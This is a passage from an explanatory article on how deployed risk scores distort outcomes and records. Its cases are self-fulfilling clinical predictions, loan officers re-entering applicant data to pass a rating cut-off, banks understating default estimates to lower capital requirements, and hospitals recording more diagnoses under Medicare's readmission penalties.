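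A low-risk score can turn out too low because it leads doctors to give less care. Zezulka and Genin describe a model of pneumonia deaths in which a history of asthma lowered the estimated risk. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat at home, these patients would have died more often than it predicted. Such an error shows up in the data, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast of high risk is harder to detect because the outcomes match it.

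### When accuracy rises and patients do worse

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a model can do harm without any loss of discrimination. In their example, a medical center wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

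Suppose 60% of 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumors survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Among another 1,000 with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. Once the center follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, the AUC rises to 0.68 and 150 more patients die within six months.

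| Hypothetical case | AUC before use | AUC in use | Calibration in use | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary scores for deals | 0.50 | 0.68 | Exact | No extra sales |
| Correct readmission scores, with calls to high-risk patients | 0.57 | 0.50 | High scores 10 points too high | 100 fewer readmissions |
| Survival scores that decide who gets radiotherapy | 0.60 | 0.68 | Low scores 15 points too high | 150 more deaths |

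Calibration is more informative if an analyst checks it on data from both before and after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated in both periods only if using it changed no one's treatment, or changed treatment only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. If a readmission score stays perfectly calibrated after a hospital starts calling high-risk patients, the calls have had no effect on readmissions. The arbitrary deal scores would fail the check on old records because deals in both groups closed 30% of the time. These proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no input and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real records mix several treatments and changes over time, so a score could look calibrated in both periods because separate errors cancel.

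### Outcomes nobody sees

Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) adds selective labels to the performative prediction framework. In this setting, a bank sees every applicant's inputs but sees the outcome only if the applicant's score passes the cut-off.

Missing outcomes distort measures of accuracy even when every score is right. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each of three groups, with default risks of 2%, 8% and 30%, and scores all of them correctly. The AUC among all 3,000 would be 0.77. If the bank refuses the riskiest group, the AUC among the loans it makes is 0.66, so a stricter cut-off makes the same model look worse without any gaming. The cut-off can also hide a real error. If the group scored at 30% would really have defaulted at 10%,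 the bank's records of loans made under this cut-off could not show it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit algorithms that found that, in practice, tests on approved applicants systematically misstate accuracy for all applicants.

Lenders try to fill the gap by *reject inference*, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit reports to check whether refused mortgage applicants had fallen behind on any other debt 24 months later. Nearly all of them had credit reports, and as expected they defaulted more often than approved applicants. The method is a reasonable substitute, though a missed credit card payment is weaker evidence of how someone would repay a mortgage than a missed mortgage payment.

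Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested reject inference, which infers the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, against data from a randomized trial that represented the full population of borrowers. Reject inference improved the scoring model only modestly. Correcting how the lender evaluates the model was more valuable, raising estimated profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept.

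Gaming also damages these records. When a loan officer overstates an applicant's income to get a refused application approved, the bank still sees whether the borrower repays, but it records the result under the wrong income.

### Testing a score by withholding it

Accuracy after deployment measures how closely scores match what happened. Whether a score is useful depends on what would have happened without it, which can't be observed in the same case. An organization can compare outcomes with and without the score by withholding it from some decisions.

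The simplest test is to calculate scores for a few months without showing them to anyone. Zezulka and Genin contrast public predictions with private ones that cannot influence anything because they stay in a desk drawer. If the arbitrary deal scores were hidden this way, both groups of deals would close at 30%. A hidden trial tests only the predictions, though, so a hospital would still not know whether calling its high-risk patients helps.

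Allocating support at random would answer that question too. If the sales manager gave extra support to a randomly chosen half of the 200 deals, supported deals would close at 45% and the others at 15%, whatever their scores. High-scoring and low-scoring deals would both close 30% of the time overall. The company would learn that support works and that the scores don't help it decide which deals to support.

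Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a *cluster-randomized trial*, in which some randomly chosen caregivers can see the model's predictions and others cannot. Randomizing whole teams also makes sense in sales, where extra support for one deal takes time away from another on the same team. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, agree that such trials are the gold standard but call them costly, hard to organize and sometimes unethical. A trial can also take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

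Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a permanent version, a *holdout set* of randomly chosen people for whom nobody calculates a score. In the readmission example, patients with kidney disease in the holdout set would return 30% of the time, while those with scores and calls would return 20% of the time. The hospital could refit its model on the holdout patients and keep kidney disease as a warning sign. It could not refit the model on patients who had a score but no call, because the hospital didn't call them due to their low scores.

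Patients in the holdout set do not get whatever benefit the score brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this is often the lesser harm, since the alternatives leave everyone with less accurate scores. They prove that, if the holdout set is the right size, the total harm from using it grows only in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. A hospital system eight times as large would have about four times the total harm, or half as much per patient. The proof assumes that risks drift over time and that the benefit of a score depends directly on its accuracy.

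An organization that cannot randomize can compare cases just above and just below a cut-off. Patients with scores of 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly alike, so if treatment starts at 10%, a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this method for models that change during the study. It assumes that patients and clinicians cannot systematically alter the inputs to influence treatment. A bonus tied to a cut-off gives staff a reason to alter them, and they are most likely to have done so in cases just on the favorable side.

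Another approach is to replace the single score with two, the risk if the organization acts and the risk if it does not. The patient with kidney disease would have scores of 20% with a call and 30% without one, and neither number becomes wrong when the nurse decides whether to call. An organization cannot get these estimates by changing the treatment input in an ordinary model. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, it estimates a five-year risk of 15% if she takes blood pressure medication and 11% if she doesn't. The estimate is higher with medication because people who take it tend to have had health problems that the model leaves out. Valid estimates for both options need data from randomized trials, or strong assumptions about why some people received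 the treatment.

Where a score also decides pay, a trial can vary the pay rule separately. A bank could remove the score from the bonus calculation at randomly chosen branches, tell the staff in advance, and compare the incomes they record with those recorded at other branches. If recorded incomes are higher at the branches that kept the bonus rule, the rule has changed what staff enter. Comparing repayment among borrowers with the same recorded income would then help show whether borrowers at those branches are really better off.

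## Credit scoring: loan officers who re-enter the data

Bankers call information *hard* when it is numerical and can in principle be checked, such as an income or a debt, and *soft* when it is an officer's impression of an applicant. A bank that distrusts its officers' judgment can build its ratings from hard information alone. The European bank described in the first section did this, but its officers still typed in the data. Berg and colleagues studied how much this let the officers change the ratings.

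An officer could change an entry and request a new rating at any time before booking the loan. Each request is a *scoring trial*. The 242,011 applications went through 442,255 trials, an average of 1.83 each, and one application went through 69. The bank's official systems kept only the last trial for each application. One risk management system archived every trial, but the bank rarely used it and loan officers generally didn't know about it. Researchers could use this archive to compare officers' first entries with their later ones.

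To tell honest correction from manipulation, Berg and colleagues looked at when officers ran extra trials, what they changed, and whether the borrowers later defaulted.

### The cut-off moves from 14 to 11

In January 2009 the bank's managers tightened the cut-off from rating 14 to rating 11 but left each officer's sales targets unchanged, so officers had to meet them with fewer eligible customers. An applicant rated 12 could get a loan in December but not in January, although the rating formula and the bonus were the same.

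After the change, the average number of trials for applications first rated 12 rose from 1.93 to 2.76, though it should have stayed about the same if officers ran extra trials only to correct mistakes. The average also rose by 0.65 for applications first rated 13 and by 0.49 for those first rated 14, and it hardly moved for ratings 1 to 10. At rating 15 it fell from 3.23 to 2.73, because an application that had been one notch short of approval was now four notches short.

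The jump in the number of trials moved with the cut-off. Before the change, the average rose from 2.09 trials at a first rating of 14 to 3.23 at 15. Afterward, it rose from 1.93 at 11 to 2.76 at 12. Messier applications during the recession would not explain why trials increased at ratings of 12 to 14, fell at 15 and beyond, and barely changed among the safest applicants. After controls for the rating, customer, loan and officer, applications whose first rating missed the cut-off had roughly 30% more trials.

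Applications did not bunch just inside the cut-off on the first trial. Officers seem to have entered roughly the data they had and started adjusting it after a rejection. The number of trials would not reveal an officer skilled enough to enter adjusted numbers that passed the first time, but the lack of bunching suggests that few officers did this.

Officers also ran more trials for larger loans, which earned them larger fees. They ran fewer for existing customers, whose ratings depend more on account history that an officer can't edit. Officers who had closed few loans in the previous three months ran more trials, but this link disappears when each officer is compared only with their own record at other times. The link may reflect lasting differences between officers more than the pressure of a bad quarter.

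### Five trials for a 4,000-euro loan

On the afternoon of May 4, 2009, an officer entered an application for a loan of 4,000 euros. The officer then changed only the income and liabilities, leaving the customer's recorded assets at 1,800 euros and monthly costs at 1,080 euros.

| Trial | Time | Monthly income (euros) | Liabilities (euros) | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4:03:24 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
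| 2 | 4:14:28 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 3 | 4:15:00 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer rejects it by hand |
| 4 | 4:15:31 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 5 | 4:16:23 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Accepted |

The extra 50 euros of income could have been an honest correction, and it did not change the rating. Half a minute later the officer removed 13,000 euros of debt, and the application passed. The officer then rejected it manually and entered liabilities of 19,000 euros, which may have been closer to the truth. When that version failed, the officer went back to liabilities of 10,000 euros and booked the loan.

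The financial score depends largely on the ratio of assets to liabilities and the ratio of income minus costs to liabilities. In the first trial they were 7.8% and 3.6%. The higher income raised only the second ratio, to 3.8%. With liabilities of 10,000 euros the ratios became 18% and 8.7%, and with 19,000 euros they were 9.5% and 4.6%. Leaving out a debt improves both ratios, and no document shows that it is missing.

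Berg and colleagues present this loan as a particularly striking case, so it is not evidence of how common such behavior was. To measure that, they compared the first and last trials of every application.

### The entries that officers changed

Among applications that failed the first trial, the final rating was on average 0.63 notches better than the first, and 15.8% ended up passing the cut-off. Among applications that passed the first trial, the rating improved by only 0.02 notches.

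Nearly all of the improvement came from the financial score, which officers could influence. For applications that failed at first, it rose by 0.188 on average. The external credit score, the socio-demographic score and the scores for existing accounts and loans each rose by less than 0.01. The bank turns the five scores s₁ to s₅ into a default probability with the formula

PD = 1/(1 + exp(α + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)),

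where α is a constant. A rise of 0.188 in any one score therefore cuts the estimated odds of default by about 17%. The average estimated default probability of the initially rejected applications fell from 5.4% to 4.8%, while that of the other applications stayed at 0.48%.

Defaults were higher when officers reduced a customer's recorded liabilities or costs. Cutting recorded monthly costs by 10% between the first and last trial was associated with a default rate about 0.24 percentage points higher. Increases in recorded income and assets had no detectable link with default. Berg and colleagues attribute this difference to paperwork, since an officer needs a document to add income or assets but can reduce costs and liabilities by ignoring some of them. Defaults were also higher when officers made their changes quickly, as one would expect if they were trying out numbers instead of checking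 them.

### Loans with many trials defaulted more often

If extra trials only corrected mistakes, loans with a final rating of 11 should be equally risky however many trials they took. Berg and colleagues compared default rates over the first 12 months of each loan.

| Period and final rating | Default rate, one or two trials | Default rate, more than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2009: 12 | 5.20% | 5.69% |
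| Before January 2009: 13 | 7.76% | 6.35% |
| Before January 2009: 14 (cut-off) | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| After January 2009: 9 | 2.77% | 2.60% |
| After January 2009: 10 | 3.91% | 4.31% |
| After January 2009: 11 (cut-off) | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap is large and statistically clear only at the cut-off in each period. Rating 11 was the cut-off only after January 2009. Before then, the gap at that rating was 1.1 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Afterward it was 2.3 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

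The comparison probably understates the effect, because a single dishonest change takes only two trials, so those loans are counted among the ones with few trials. Across all loans, after controlling for rating, customer, loan and officer, an increase from 1 to 2.63 trials was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average default rate of 2.49%.

Both kinds of accuracy suffered at the cut-off, because loans with default rates of 7.83% and 10.11% had the same rating, as in the earlier example of disguised loans. Berg and colleagues report no AUC, so the loss of discrimination across the whole portfolio is unknown. They found little sign that accuracy suffered away from the cut-off.

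### Why the first rating was the informative one

Suppose two borrowers, Ana and Ben, both end with a rating of 11. Ana gets it on the first trial. Ben first gets a 12, and the officer then lowers his recorded liabilities. If this corrects a mistake, Ben should default about as often as Ana. If the officer made up the new figure, Ben should default about as often as a borrower rated 12.

Berg and colleagues tested this on all the loans by using both the first rating and the later change in it to predict default. Only the first rating was informative, which suggests that the new entries added little true information. They describe this result in the text without publishing the estimates, so it is weaker support than the default rates at the cut-off.

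If officers made only true corrections but rechecked only rejected applications, as in the earlier case, their changes would make the entries more accurate, and the change in rating should help predict default. The finding therefore fits invented data better than selective rechecking. A bank would still take a risk by relying on first entries instead. Officers left those entries unmanipulated because they believed nobody kept them, and they would have a reason to adjust them if they knew the first trial counted.

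The trial counts and default rates above come from the 2013 working paper. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), also uses almost a quarter million applications and reaches the same conclusion. It estimates that the incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread among officers, and low performers manipulated more toward the end of the year, which supports the idea that officers respond to sales pressure.

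Every officer at this bank had the same kind of bonus, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without one. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) found default rates 28% higher in an experiment elsewhere that moved loan officers from fixed salaries to volume-based pay. The problem extends beyond consumer loans to small-business lending, where Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that officers propose inflated ratings and that the colleagues who review those ratings expect the inflation and partly reverse it.

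### Banks that estimate their own capital requirements

A bank, like a loan officer, can benefit from lower default estimates. Regulators require banks to finance part of each loan with their owners' money, called equity or capital, as a buffer against losses. A lower requirement lets a bank lend more with the same equity. Under the older rule, a bank generally needed 8 euros of capital for every 100 euros of unsecured lending to a company, however safe the company was. The international Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks with approved models base the requirement on their own default estimates.

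At the median estimated default risk of 0.38% a year, the bank must use about 5.2 euros of its owners' money per 100 euros of unsecured loan. If the true risk is 0.54%, it should use about 6.1 euros. The bank's own estimate therefore determines this amount, and supervisors find it hard to check the estimate for any one borrower, because most borrowers don't default whether the estimate is right or wrong.

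Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied corporate loans from 2008 to 2012 at the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so a bank's capital requirement could depend on its own default estimates for some loans but not for others. The bank reported estimates for both kinds of loan. A default estimate describes the company, not the particular loan, so two banks lending to the same company should arrive at similar figures.

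For loans where the estimate set the capital requirement, the average estimated default probability was 1.76%, but 2.59% defaulted. For the same banks' other loans, the average estimate was 2.62% and 2.17% defaulted. When a company had both kinds of loan in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital. Calibration therefore suffered where the estimate had become a target.

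The models that set capital requirements separated defaulting companies from the rest slightly better than the other models did. The incentive may still have harmed ranking, because banks and supervisors began with the models that had the most data and the best record. Those models might have ranked borrowers even better under the old rule.

The understatement was largest for the companies that banks rated safest. For these companies, a small cut in the default estimate saves the most capital, because the capital requirement rises steeply at low estimates and more slowly at high ones. The table divides the loans into four groups with the same number of loans in each.

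| Bank's default estimate | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per 100 euros, from the estimate | Capital per 100 euros, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The estimates rank the groups correctly by risk but are far too low. Honest error probably explains part of the gradient, since a company whose estimate is too low by chance is more likely to land in the lowest group. But chance errors in both directions would not make the estimates too low on average. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital for these unsecured loans, an increase of 76%, if the requirement had been based on actual default rates.

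Banks with less spare capital understated risk more. Among loans for which the estimate mattered, banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower gave, on average, an estimate about 2% lower for the same company in the same year. A supervisor therefore could not fully correct the estimates by multiplying every bank's figures by the same factor, because the weakest banks would still look safer than they are.

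### Deliberate understatement or a winner's curse

The banks do not seem to have rewritten old estimates, since the estimates for existing loans did not change detectably when those loans moved to the new approach. The problem was concentrated in new loans. Default rates exceeded estimates by more for loans from the year after the reform than for loans from the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans still under the old rule showed no such difference.

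One explanation is that staff stopped recording unfavorable soft information, which a bank's model may use alongside the accounts. Another is the *winner's curse*, which requires no intent. If several banks compete for a company, the one whose model is most optimistic about it can offer the best terms and is likely to win the loan, so the loans on its books will tend to be those whose risk it has underestimated. Its estimates will then be too low even if every input is true. The banks with approved models did expand their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimates.

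Interest rates suggest that banks knew their estimates understated the risk. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans whose estimates set capital requirements and 7.9% on the others, so they seem to have priced in a risk that their estimates left out. The evidence on prices is thinner, because Behn and colleagues had to infer interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They do not allege fraud. Their later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), concludes that large banks often used their freedom in modeling to reduce capital requirements.

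Plosser and Santos (2014) compared US banks that held shares of the same loan and found that banks with less capital gave lower default estimates for the same borrower. Behn and colleagues cite this study as confirming their results in a different setting. Because the comparison is between banks, it concerns the level of the estimates, and so their calibration. Plosser and Santos also found that the estimates of weakly capitalized banks explained loan prices less well, so those estimates may have contained less information too.

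### Default models after lenders sell the loans

A default model can also fail when a lender reports every input truthfully but stops acting on information the model leaves out. In *securitization*, a lender sells its loans to investors, who judge them by a short list of reported facts, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Suppose two mortgage applicants look the same on that list, but one has told the lender that her working hours are about to be cut. A lender that will keep the loan has a reason to refuse her or charge her more, but a lender that will sell it gets the same price for either loan.

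Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied this problem in securitized American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued from 1997 to 2006. As securitization grew, lenders came to set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors. Among borrowers with the same reported facts, credit quality fell in ways that investors could not see. A model fitted to loans from low-securitization years then predicted too few defaults in high-securitization years, mainly among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

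Calibration worsened because the model underestimated default risk. Discrimination also worsened, because the errors varied across borrowers and the interest rate became a worse predictor of default. Checking the reported entries would not have prevented this. The model had learned how credit scores related to default when lenders also screened borrowers on other information, and the same score implied a different risk once lenders stopped doing so.

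### How well banks rank borrowers now

Howes and Weitzner (2025), in *Bank Information Production Over the Business Cycle*, provide newer evidence on ranking from the default estimates that large US banks report to the Federal Reserve for corporate loans of at least $1 million. Their main sample covers new loans from late 2014 through 2021, with defaults tracked through 2023. They calculated the AUC of the estimates separately for periods when county unemployment was above and below its usual level.

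The banks ranked new borrowers more accurately when local unemployment was high. The improvement was larger for big loans and for loans with high expected losses, where a mistake costs more. Ranking was less accurate where house prices were rising fast. Rising prices make collateral more valuable, which gives a bank less reason to look closely at the borrower. Howes and Weitzner conclude that banks gather more information when the information is worth more to them. If so, the AUC depends partly on how hard a bank works to assess its borrowers, and it can fall in good times even if nobody manipulates an entry.

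The estimates were too high on average, whereas Germany's were too low. The average estimate was 1.63%, but only 1.13% of loans defaulted within two years. The estimates also exaggerated the differences between borrowers. Among comparable loans, a default estimate one percentage point higher corresponded to a default rate only about 0.4 points higher. The study doesn't test whether capital requirements affected the estimates, so it can't show that American banks resisted the incentive that German banks seem to have followed.

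Even so, the estimates still predicted default after Howes and Weitzner accounted for the borrower's size, debt and profits and for the terms of the loan. When they used the estimate and the interest rate together to predict default, the estimate kept its predictive power, while the interest rate lost much of its own. In the German loans, by contrast, the interest rate had reflected risk that the estimate left out.

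## Hospital penalties: expected readmissions and the recording of illness

Unlike a loan officer, who benefits from a lower risk estimate, a hospital in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program gains when its patients' estimated risk goes up, because its penalty depends on the ratio of actual to expected readmissions.

### How one more diagnosis changes the comparison

The models for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia use age, sex and 25 to 39 yes-or-no entries for particular diagnoses, depending on the condition. These diagnoses come from inpatient and outpatient claims in the twelve months before the admission (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019, *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*). The models leave out many diagnoses that appear only on the claim for the admission. To raise the predicted readmission rate for its heart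 failure patients, a hospital therefore has to record more illness during their earlier care, some of which may have taken place elsewhere, and this is slower and less certain than changing a borrower's recorded debts.

Suppose a simple model estimates the probability of readmission as F(−1.7 + 0.2n), where F is the logistic function and n is the number of chronic conditions on a patient's earlier claims. The estimate is 21.4% for a patient with two recorded conditions and 25.0% for one with three. A hospital treats 400 heart failure patients, and 90 are readmitted. If all 400 have two recorded conditions, the model predicts 86 readmissions, and the ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 1.05. If the hospital's clinics had recorded one more condition for every patient, the model would have predicted 100, and the same 90 readmissions would give a ratio of 0.90.

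The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, divides hospitals into five peer groups by their share of patients with Medicaid and compares each hospital's ratio with its group's median, according to IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026). If the median is 1.00, the extra diagnoses save this hospital from a penalty.

If every hospital in the group records one more condition per patient, all the ratios fall by 14%. The median drops to 0.86, and the hospital at 0.90 is again 5% above it. The hospitals have paid for more record keeping but the penalties are the same, much as when every borrower adds 500 euros to their income. A researcher who used the same model to track readmissions nationally, however, would see a 14% improvement even though actual readmissions had not changed.

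### Recorded illness and the fall in readmissions

Congress created the program in March 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012. Adjusted readmission rates fell quickly in between, which many people took as evidence that the incentive worked.

Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) examined 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014 at 3,259 hospitals in the program and 1,115 control hospitals outside it. They attributed 63% of the reported reduction to the way hospitals recorded diagnoses, according to *Hospital readmission reduction*, a summary by their own university, the University of Michigan. The number of secondary diagnoses, those other than the main reason for the stay, rose by 39% at program hospitals and 20% at the controls.

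The difference between 39% and 20% looks like the effect of the penalty. Andrew Ryan, one of the researchers, said program hospitals might have recorded too little illness before 2010 instead of too much afterward. He added, though, that health care providers have a long history of raising recorded severity when it pays. Either way, the adjusted rate would fall even if the same number of patients came back.

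### More room on the claim form

Ody and colleagues found that a change in the electronic claim form explained much of the increase. Until the end of 2010, most hospitals sent Medicare a version with room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth for the external cause of an injury. The new version, which CMS encouraged hospitals to use from January 2011, had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed, as one would expect if the old form had been cutting off longer lists.

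To measure the effect, Ody and colleagues calculated every patient's risk score twice, once from all the recorded diagnoses and once from only the first nine on each claim. They then computed an adjusted readmission rate for each month:

adjusted rate = average rate over the whole period × (actual rate that month ÷ average risk score that month).

If the average and actual rates both stay at 20%, a rise in the average score from 20% to 21% lowers the adjusted rate to 19%. The table gives the yearly change in the adjusted rate, in percentage points, for the three original conditions.

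| Period | All recorded diagnoses | First nine on each claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to March 2010, before the law | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| April 2010 to September 2012, before penalties | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| October 2012 to November 2014, with penalties | −0.44 | −0.56 |

After the law passed, the yearly decline sped up by 1.04 points when all diagnoses were counted, but by 0.54 points, or 48% less, when only nine were. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, the extra diagnosis slots therefore accounted for about 1.25 points of apparent improvement, and the other 1.35 points need another explanation.

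The form change can also explain why program hospitals recorded more new diagnoses than the controls. Ody and colleagues used critical access hospitals as controls. These hospitals are small and mostly rural, and their patients had fewer diagnoses to begin with. Suppose a typical program patient has 13 diagnoses worth recording and a typical control patient has 11. A form with nine slots lists nine diagnoses for each patient. With 25 slots, the count rises by 44% at the program hospital and 22% at the control hospital. This gap is about as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, although nobody in the example is responding to a penalty.

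### A response to the penalty or to the form?

To explain the remaining 1.35 points, Ody and colleagues compared the three program conditions with the same conditions at critical access hospitals and with other conditions at program hospitals. Neither comparison gave clear evidence that the program itself had reduced readmissions.

Compared with critical access hospitals, the extra decline was 0.18 points over the 30 months, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with other conditions, it was 0.54 points and statistically clear, but the conditions in the program had started from a higher rate, about 20.5%. A 5% fall takes 1 point off a rate of 20% but only 0.7 points off a rate of 14%. When Ody and colleagues compared percentage declines instead, the difference shrank to about 0.25 points and was no longer statistically clear. They concluded that the program either had no effect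 or reduced readmissions everywhere, by about half as much as earlier studies suggested.

Cutting the list at nine diagnoses removes both the clerical effect and any gaming in the later slots, but keeps any gaming in the first nine. The 48% is therefore the share due to the extra slots, whatever the hospitals' motives for filling them.

In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of motive in 48 million Medicare discharges from 2,850 hospitals. They counted condition categories, the broad groups of diagnosis codes that CMS uses in its risk models. The average patient had 1.70 recorded categories in 2008 and 2.67 in 2015. On January 1, 2011, when the number of slots for diagnosis codes increased, the average jumped by 0.35, about a third of the total rise. Patients' average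 age did not jump that day, so a sudden change in the mix of patients is an unlikely cause.

The jump was 17.7% for the three conditions in the program and 17.9% for all others. If hospitals had filled the new slots mainly to avoid penalties, one might expect a larger jump for the program's conditions. But this test is weaker than it looks, because the risk models use claims from the whole previous year. To raise the scores of its future heart failure patients, a hospital would have to record more during their stays for other problems too.

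Electronic health records provide better evidence of an incentive effect. From 2011 the federal government paid hospitals that adopted them and used them in specified ways. After a hospital qualified, the number of recorded categories per patient rose by 0.195 for the penalty program's conditions and fell by 0.016 for the others. New software alone should have affected both groups similarly. The measure that sets Medicare's payment for a stay fell slightly for the penalty program's conditions, so a general push for higher bills doesn't explain the pattern.

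Sukul and colleagues suggest that the penalties gave hospitals a reason to record more illness, and that the extra slots and new software let them do it. They also found larger jumps at larger hospitals, which may have more coding staff but may also have sicker patients with longer lists of diagnoses. CMS did not publish the details of its risk models until 2012, so hospitals in 2011 knew only in general terms that more recorded illness would help them.

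All of these studies used claims without checking them against medical charts. They measure coding intensity, the number and severity of the diagnoses a hospital records for equally sick patients. They can't show how much of the increase was upcoding, which means recording more illness than the patient's condition supports.

### Ranking held up while expected numbers rose

Sukul and colleagues also tested whether the fuller records predicted readmission better. They fitted models with and without the recorded conditions, one set to discharges before January 2011 and another to later ones. The C-statistic, or AUC, hardly changed.

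| Discharges | C-statistic without recorded conditions | C-statistic with them |
|---|---|---|
| All, before January 2011 | 0.609 | 0.647 |
| All, after | 0.604 | 0.651 |
| Program conditions, before | 0.562 | 0.603 |
| Program conditions, after | 0.563 | 0.613 |

The recorded conditions added 0.038 to the C-statistic for all patients before the change and 0.047 after it. If hospitals had filled the new slots with invented diagnoses, the model would probably have ranked patients less accurately. The small gain suggests that the new entries included some real information, though not much for a 57% increase in recorded conditions.

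Sukul and colleagues infer from this result and the sudden jump in 2011 that the rise reflects coding practice more than sicker patients. The C-statistics only weakly support this inference, because a real rise in illness among all patients could also leave the ranking unchanged.

The C-statistics also can't rule out a loss of calibration. Sukul and colleagues fitted a new model for each period, so the weight on each diagnosis could adjust to the fuller records. A hospital's penalty depends on whether its expected number of readmissions is right relative to other hospitals, which the C-statistic doesn't measure.

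Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients with the same mix of illness. At each, half the patients have a 15% risk of readmission and half have a 25% risk, so each hospital has 200 readmissions. Hospital A records more diagnoses, which raises its patients' scores by a tenth, to 16.5% and 27.5%. Its expected number of readmissions rises to 220, so its ratio of actual to expected readmissions is 0.91, while Hospital B's is 1.00. The C-statistic for all 2,000 patients is 0.58 with or without the inflated scores.

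If CMS scales all the scores down so that the total matches the 400 readmissions that occurred, the ratios become 0.95 and 1.05. The model is then calibrated overall, but Hospital B looks worse than average because it recorded less illness. Scaling every hospital's scores equally corrects the national average but leaves this comparison unfair. The larger jump at bigger hospitals in 2011 suggests that hospitals did differ in how much illness they recorded.

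### Evidence that patients were sicker

MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, thinks part of the increase in recorded illness was real. It found that the unadjusted readmission rate for heart failure stayed between 21.3% and 21.6% from 2014 to 2017, while risk-adjusted rates kept falling. From 2010 to 2017, the adjusted heart failure rate fell from 23.9% to 20.5%.

Some of MedPAC's evidence doesn't depend on coding intensity. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions per Medicare member fell by 9.1% for heart failure and by 21.9% for pneumonia, probably in part because doctors treated more of the milder cases outside the hospital. The average age of heart failure patients rose from 80.5 to 80.8. The share who went home without home health care fell from 49.1% to 45.1%, and more went to hospice. These changes are modest, but they all suggest the patients still being admitted were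 somewhat sicker.

MedPAC reports that even the unadjusted readmission rate for all conditions fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016. It had first published 15.0% for 2016, but that figure left out readmissions that took place after the fiscal year ended. MedPAC credits the program with reducing readmissions but says the size of the effect is hard to determine.

The cause of that decline is less certain. Ody and colleagues found similar declines where the program did not apply, after adjusting for starting readmission rates. *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* compared hospitals by Medicare patients' share of bed days. The penalty should matter most where that share is high, but those hospitals did not reduce readmissions more than others.

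### Pneumonia recorded as sepsis

The main diagnosis determines which patients the program counts. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and pneumonia is one of its most common causes, so a doctor may be able to choose which to record as the main reason for a stay. Sukul and colleagues found that septicemia discharges rose from 227,960 in 2008 to 409,527 in 2014, while pneumonia discharges fell from 325,065 to 258,547.

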